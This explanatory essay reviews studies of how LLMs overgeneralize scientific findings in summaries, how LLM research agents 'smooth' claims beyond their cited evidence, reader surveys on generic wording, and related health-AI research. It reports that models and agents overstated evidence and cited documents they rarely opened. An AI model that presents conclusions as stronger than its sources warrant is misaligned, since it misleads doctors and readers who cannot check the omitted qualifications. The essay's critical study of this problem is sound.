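Good and bad models differ less than the paper suggests. Peters and Chin-Yee list ChatGPT-4.5 among six models that overgeneralized significantly, and they recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But with the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 generalized summaries (p = 0.047) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 (p = 0.064), both about twice the number in the abstracts. Neither p-value is below 0.025, the threshold Peters and Chin-Yee set in the methods section to allow for multiple tests.

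### Temperature, prompts and newer models

Temperature is a setting that controls the randomness of a model's word choices. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Programmers can use this finding, but many chatbot apps do not let people change the setting.

The accuracy prompt backfired, raising the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9 compared with the simple prompt. The number of generalized summaries from DeepSeek rose from 46 to 87. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only Claude model that received the accuracy prompt, the number fell from 31 to 24.

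Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the models may show something like the human tendency to think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test this. The prompt may also have failed because it did not explain what counts as an inaccuracy. A model can get every fact right and still leave out "26 weeks". That would explain why the prompt did not help, but not why it made most models worse.

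The finding that newer models did worse has exceptions too. LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized far more than LLaMA 2, and ChatGPT-4o more than GPT-4 Turbo. But ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both GPT models, and with the simple prompt, DeepSeek did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo.

Peters and Chin-Yee offer several explanations for the trend. Developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of answers, and raters may prefer confident, widely applicable statements to cautious ones. New training can also disrupt a model's existing skills, and models may pick up overgeneralization from scientific texts. Peters and Chin-Yee did not compare a model before and after a particular kind of training, so these explanations are conjecture. They think ChatGPT-4.5 fits their account because it was still a "research preview", but that label is weak evidence of how OpenAI had trained it.

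### Whether a broader summary is a worse one

The coders compared summaries with the wording of the original text and did not judge whether the evidence warranted a broader claim. If several other trials had shown that dulaglutide was safe and effective in young people, LLaMA's sentence could be true and still count as an overgeneralization.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most cautious texts scientists write, and that readers often want a summary to interpret the findings. Grawitch concludes that the study measures how faithful summaries are to a text and provides much less information about whether LLMs distort the evidence.

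Peters and Chin-Yee had anticipated part of this objection. They accept that generics can be justified and can make science easier to understand. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the claims in the text, because its authors may have avoided a broader claim for lack of evidence. That is convincing for a doctor who can't see what the LLM left out. The point about what summaries are for is also weaker because the experts who summarized the same articles for busy clinicians in *Journal Watch* did not broaden the conclusions significantly.

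The treatment of hedged claims is harder to defend. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that "the study suggests" that the drug enoxaparin prevents blood clots better than aspirin after hip or knee replacement. The coders counted this as generalized because the original reported, in the past tense, more clots with aspirin within 90 days. Peters and Chin-Yee argue that a hedged claim can still go further than the researchers chose to. LLaMA's sentence omits the 90 days, but it keeps the operations, the comparison and the direction of the result, and makes clear that the claim comes from a single study. A count that treats it the same as the dulaglutide sentence cannot measure how much harm the summaries would do.

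### Press coverage and advice

Some coverage of the study also overgeneralized. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases, though the study had measured how broad the conclusions were, not whether they were true. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applied the fivefold figure to Llama and to all 4,900 summaries.

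Chin-Yee and Peters made a similar slip in an article for The Conversation, which Stuff (2025) republished. They wrote that fewer than 10 percent of the generalizing papers in their 2024 review "offered any justification". In the review, 10.2 percent gave a reason related to nationality, and 27.4 percent gave some reason that could support a broader claim.

The article illustrates the problem with an invented trial in multiple myeloma. The treatment gives 498 European patients a median of 4.6 more months before their disease progresses, and 60 percent of them have serious side effects. A writer might be tempted to shorten this to "The drug has acceptable toxicity", but many of those patients might disagree.

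Chin-Yee and Peters advise journals to set clearer rules for how authors describe findings. They advise researchers who use LLMs to prefer models like Claude and to remember that asking for accuracy can increase overgeneralization. They suggest that developers could build in prompts for cautious language and test models for overgeneralization before release. They also recommend setting the temperature to 0 and using hidden instructions that make a model report results in the past tense.

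The advice about particular models is out of date, because every model in the study dates from March 2025 or earlier. Grawitch later tried the three prompts on the study's own text with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same shifts did not reliably appear, though Grawitch tested only that article and calls the test anecdotal. The past-tense instruction would automatically improve a model's score, because the coders counted verb tense, but a doctor who reads "the drug was effective" still doesn't know whether anyone over 75 took it.

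### Claim smoothing in 2026

Researchers now also use LLM agents to find many documents and write a report with citations. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven such systems on questions from four datasets. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" when part of the evidence supports it but, as a whole, it is stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant.

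Singha Roy and colleagues' method first extracts a report's main conclusions. One LLM agent searches the cited documents for support for each conclusion, and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts it. The method then groups the evidence by topic, and an LLM judge scores each conclusion from 1, for no smoothing, to 5. The researchers treat conclusions that score 3 or more as materially misleading.

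All seven systems overstated their evidence. On the largest dataset, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27 percent for GPT Sol 5.6, 29 percent for GPT Luna 5.6, 52 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. For two open-source systems, it was 55 percent (QUEST) and 61 percent (DR Tulu).

The new ranking does not show that Claude models, the most faithful in 2025, got worse, because the two studies used different methods. Peters and Chin-Yee gave each model one text and had people check its summary for particular kinds of wording. Singha Roy and colleagues let the systems find their own sources and had an LLM judge how well each conclusion matched the evidence. Their method accepts a broad claim if the documents support it, which answers much of Grawitch's objection, but the score depends on a more subjective judgement.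 A person checked a sample of 73 conclusions and, where the judge had given a score of 3 or more, agreed only 62 percent of the time that the problem was that serious.

Part of the problem was that the agents rarely opened the documents they cited. Luna opened 19 percent of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent, so they worked mostly from search results and could miss qualifications deeper in the text. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

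## Surveys of readers and team studies of AI in health care

Chin-Yee and Peters had counted generics in papers and summaries but had not asked readers how they understood them, and a generic misleads only readers who interpret it broadly. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how laypeople, experts and two LLMs rated the same findings in different wordings. Peters conceived and managed the study, analyzed the data and wrote the first draft. Chin-Yee, the last of five authors, contributed to the design, recruitment, data collection and interpretation, and revised the manuscript.

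### How people and LLMs rated the findings

The survey used 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent articles in leading journals, half from psychology and half from biomedicine. One was "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version ("statins reduced...") and a hedged version. Twelve of the hedged versions used "the study suggests that" and six used "might".

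Each person received one of three questionnaires at random, with six conclusions in each wording. They rated each conclusion on five-point scales for how broadly it applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how much impact it had on them, such as whether they would read more about it or share it.

After exclusions, 432 people remained. The 240 experts had graduate or professional degrees, and most worked in psychology (136) or biomedicine (65). Of the 192 laypeople, 179 had an undergraduate degree and none had a higher one, so as a group they were better educated than the general public. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each supplied 50 sets of responses.

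Readers rated generics as the broadest claims. On average, they rated past-tense claims 0.36 of a point lower for breadth and hedged claims 0.30 lower (both p < 0.001). They found hedged claims less credible than generics (b = −0.14, p < 0.001) but past-tense claims slightly more credible (b = 0.05, p = 0.009), so researchers can write "reduced" instead of "reduces" without making their results less believable.

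The table shows how far four groups differed from laypeople, in points on the five-point scales.

| Group | Breadth | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (p = 0.07) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Peters and colleagues predicted that laypeople would give higher ratings than both scientists and LLMs. They were right about the psychologists and mostly right about the biomedical researchers, but both LLMs rated the conclusions higher than laypeople did on all three scales.

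The paper presents these figures as differences on generics alone, but they are probably averages over the three wordings. In the same analysis, the gap in breadth between psychologists and laypeople was 0.49 wider for past-tense claims than for generics, and 0.17 wider for hedged claims. If the gap on generics were 0.32, the average over all three wordings would be about 0.54, but a second model that pools the wordings also gives 0.32.

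If 0.32 is the average, psychologists rated generics about 0.10 narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about 0.37 narrower. ChatGPT-5 rated them about 0.18 broader and DeepSeek about 0.43 broader. The differences for biomedical researchers and DeepSeek are still clear, but those for psychologists and ChatGPT-5 are small enough to be due to chance. The LLMs' higher credibility ratings hardly change.

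### Whether the past tense helps

Experts and laypeople differed most in how they rated past-tense claims. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that psychologists rated these claims about three-quarters of a point narrower than generics, and laypeople about a quarter of a point narrower. The two LLMs rated past-tense claims and generics about equally broad.

This weakens the advice Chin-Yee and Peters gave after their 2025 study, which was to make LLMs report results in the past tense. A psychologist who reads "the treatment reduced anxiety" probably thinks of the people in the study, while a lay reader may still think of people in general. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the past tense may prevent overgeneralization less reliably than people often assume.

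The survey also tested two explanations of how scientists read generics. Scientists might share so much background knowledge that they treat "statins reduce cardiovascular events" as already hedged, in which case explicit hedges would add little and wording would affect them less than laypeople. Alternatively, they might be alert to overgeneralization and distinguish more sharply between broad and narrow wordings. The results favor the second, at least for the past tense. Only psychologists reacted significantly more strongly than laypeople to hedged claims.

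Peters and colleagues propose that this alertness comes from knowing a particular field, which is less clear. They note that experts from other disciplines did not differ significantly from laypeople on generics, but there were only 39 such experts, in two groups that were each smaller than the planned minimum of 33. In a further analysis, psychologists rated generics from psychology as narrower and less credible than those from biomedicine, which fits the proposal. Biomedical researchers did not judge generics from their own field more harshly, and they rated them as having more impact than those from psychology.

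### What the ratings can show

The survey randomly assigned the wording each person saw, so it is good evidence that wording affects ratings. It is weaker evidence about why experts and laypeople gave different ratings, since they differ in much besides their training.

A person who gives a high rating for breadth may also believe that the result holds for nearly everyone, or may only recognize that the sentence is worded that broadly. The scale was awkward for some items. One conclusion was about a polio vaccine in newborns, so it could not apply to "all people" in any ordinary sense.

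The LLM ratings show how a model responds to a type of sentence, and Peters and colleagues do not treat them as beliefs. The fifty ChatGPT-5 chats all come from one model, so they are not equivalent to responses from fifty people. More chats would better estimate that model's usual answer, but they would not show how other models respond.

Some of the LLMs' high ratings may also have been right. Many trials besides the one the survey's sentence was based on have found that statins prevent heart attacks, and DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings or scientific consensus. The researchers did not measure how familiar people were with each conclusion. They could separate the effect of wording from that of prior knowledge by repeating the experiment with invented drugs, which neither people nor LLMs could have read about.

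### "The study suggests"

At the end of the survey, participants were asked to choose the best wording for a statistically significant result with a medium effect. Of the 345 people who made a choice, 64 percent chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16 percent chose the past tense, and 6 percent chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". Another 87 people had no preference.

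ChatGPT-5 chose the generic over "this study suggests" in 52 percent of its responses. DeepSeek chose the generic only 4 percent of the time, although it had given the conclusions the highest ratings for breadth. A model's ratings are therefore a poor predictor of the wording it will recommend, and perhaps also of how it writes summaries.

In their 2025 study, Peters and Chin-Yee counted sentences with "the study suggests" as generalized. But in the survey, they and their co-authors treated such sentences as a separate category because the hedge expresses uncertainty. Participants also distinguished these sentences from generics, and rated their breadth closer to that of past-tense sentences, which Peters and Chin-Yee had counted as restricted in 2025.

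The survey does not justify moving every hedged sentence into the restricted category, because its ratings combine "the study suggests" with "might", which many people dismissed as too vague to be useful. Wording that readers prefer can also omit important facts, as the LLaMA sentence about enoxaparin did.

A fairer count would separate restricted, hedged and unqualified generic conclusions, and record missing details such as age and duration separately. The texts would have to be recoded to find out whether this would reduce the gap between LLM summaries and their originals, because some of the originals' generalized conclusions may also have been hedged.

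Hedging has drawbacks when the evidence is strong. *Communicating scientific findings with the public* (Hunsberger, Geraci and Vaid, 2026) describes two experiments in which explanations with phrases such as "evidence suggests" helped people correct health misconceptions, but those with assertive phrases such as "this is proven" worked best. "This study suggests" suits one new trial, but it would make the evidence for a result that many good trials support sound weaker than it is.

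### Calling a blood condition "cancer"

Chin-Yee also tested the effect of a single diagnostic word in an experiment on clonal cytopenia of undetermined significance. People with this condition have low blood counts without an established cause, and some of their blood cells share a mutation. These findings are not enough to diagnose a blood cancer, but the condition can progress to a myelodysplastic neoplasm or acute myeloid leukemia. Some patients need only monitoring, while those at higher risk may receive drugs.

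In February 2025, Chin-Yee, Latham and Varga surveyed 402 people in the United States and 400 in the United Kingdom for *Cancer Labeling, Risk Perception, and Treatment Choices in Clonal Cytopenia* (2025). Each participant read one of 32 descriptions of a patient with clonal cytopenia. The descriptions varied in five ways: "early blood cancer" or "blood disorder", a genetic mutation or aging as the cause, "precision" or standard treatment, "fight the disease" or neutral language, and "Alex" or "you" as the patient. Participants then rated three statements on seven-point scales.

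The table shows how much higher the ratings were with the cancer label.

| Statement | US difference (95% CI) | UK difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| The condition is serious and may threaten life | 0.69 (0.35 to 1.03) | 0.88 (0.56 to 1.20) |
| Immediate treatment is worth its risks compared with waiting | 0.59 (0.25 to 0.92) | 0.57 (0.25 to 0.89) |
| The patient should choose immediate treatment | Not significant (p = 0.06) | 0.83 (0.48 to 1.16) |

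Among British participants, the average rating for choosing immediate treatment rose from 3.25 to 4.08 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, a move from leaning against treatment to roughly neutral. Chin-Yee and colleagues suggest that access to care or its cost might explain why the American result differed. But a p-value of 0.06 is poor evidence that the label had no effect on Americans, especially since the researchers set a strict threshold of 0.005.

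Neither "fight the disease" nor "precision" had a detectable effect in the experiment, though changing the label did. This raises doubts about Chin-Yee's proposal in "A Little Bit of Cancer?" to keep the word "cancer" and weaken the expectation that patients must fight it. The researchers suggest that the effect of battle metaphors may depend on years of exposure, which one short description cannot reproduce. If so, the experiment does not count strongly against the proposal.

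The participants were imagining a diagnosis and could not ask a doctor questions. An experiment with real patients would also have to test whether a milder name led those at high risk to miss monitoring or useful treatment.

### Team studies of AI in health care

Chin-Yee was also one of many contributors to larger empirical projects on AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Equity in Oncology* (Istasy, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on the subject of his AMS fellowship. Chin-Yee, the last of nine authors, helped design the search, settled disagreements between the two people screening abstracts, and helped code the articles.

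The search covered January 2000 to August 2021 and returned 14,011 records, of which 133 met the criteria. In 58 of these, researchers discussed using AI to reduce disparities, often by making cancer screening available where specialists are scarce. One example was a smartphone program in rural India that analyzes images for signs of oral cancer and can work without a stable internet connection. In another 55, researchers used AI to study biological or social influences on cancer.

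Only 16 articles focused on bias, fewer than the reviewers expected. The review's introduction gives a well-known example from outside oncology, an algorithm that used past health spending to estimate how sick patients were and consistently underestimated the needs of Black patients. The example also illustrates Chin-Yee and Upshur's argument that data depend on prior theory, because someone had decided that spending could measure illness.

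Istasy and colleagues found that 43 of the 58 articles on reducing disparities did not compare the AI with existing care. Few researchers considered whether a poor clinic would have the trained staff, equipment and internet access to use it. Research groups from low- and middle-income countries led 11 of the 42 studies conducted in those countries. Many researchers did not explain why they needed AI instead of ordinary statistics.

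These figures describe what researchers wrote about, not how often AI helped or harmed patients, and the search ended before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers in at least one area have continued to neglect bias. None of the four primary studies in *AI-Enhanced Predictive Analytics to Optimize Tele-Oncology Implementation in Rural Settings*, a 2026 review of remote cancer care, explicitly examined algorithmic bias.

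Chin-Yee has also worked with a group based at Flinders University in Australia. He was fifth of 14 authors on *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024), which examined protections against health disinformation. These protections still vary widely between platforms, according to *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026).

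The group's other study with Chin-Yee, third of seven authors, is now mainly of historical interest. *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 between December 2023 and January 2024. The team asked the models for 6,000 short stories about doctors, surgeons and nurses and compared the pronouns with US Census figures.

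| Profession | Women in the stories, by model | Women in US Census data |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 50 to 84% | 39% |
| Surgeons | 36 to 80% | 18% |
| Nurses | 98 to 100% | 88% |

In all three professions, the models wrote about women more often than would be expected from the census figures. But stereotypes appeared when the researchers added adjectives to another 43,200 requests. In every model, fewer than 12 percent of the doctors and surgeons were women when the adjective was "arrogant", "impolite" or "unempathetic". Nurses were at least 92 percent female whatever the adjective.
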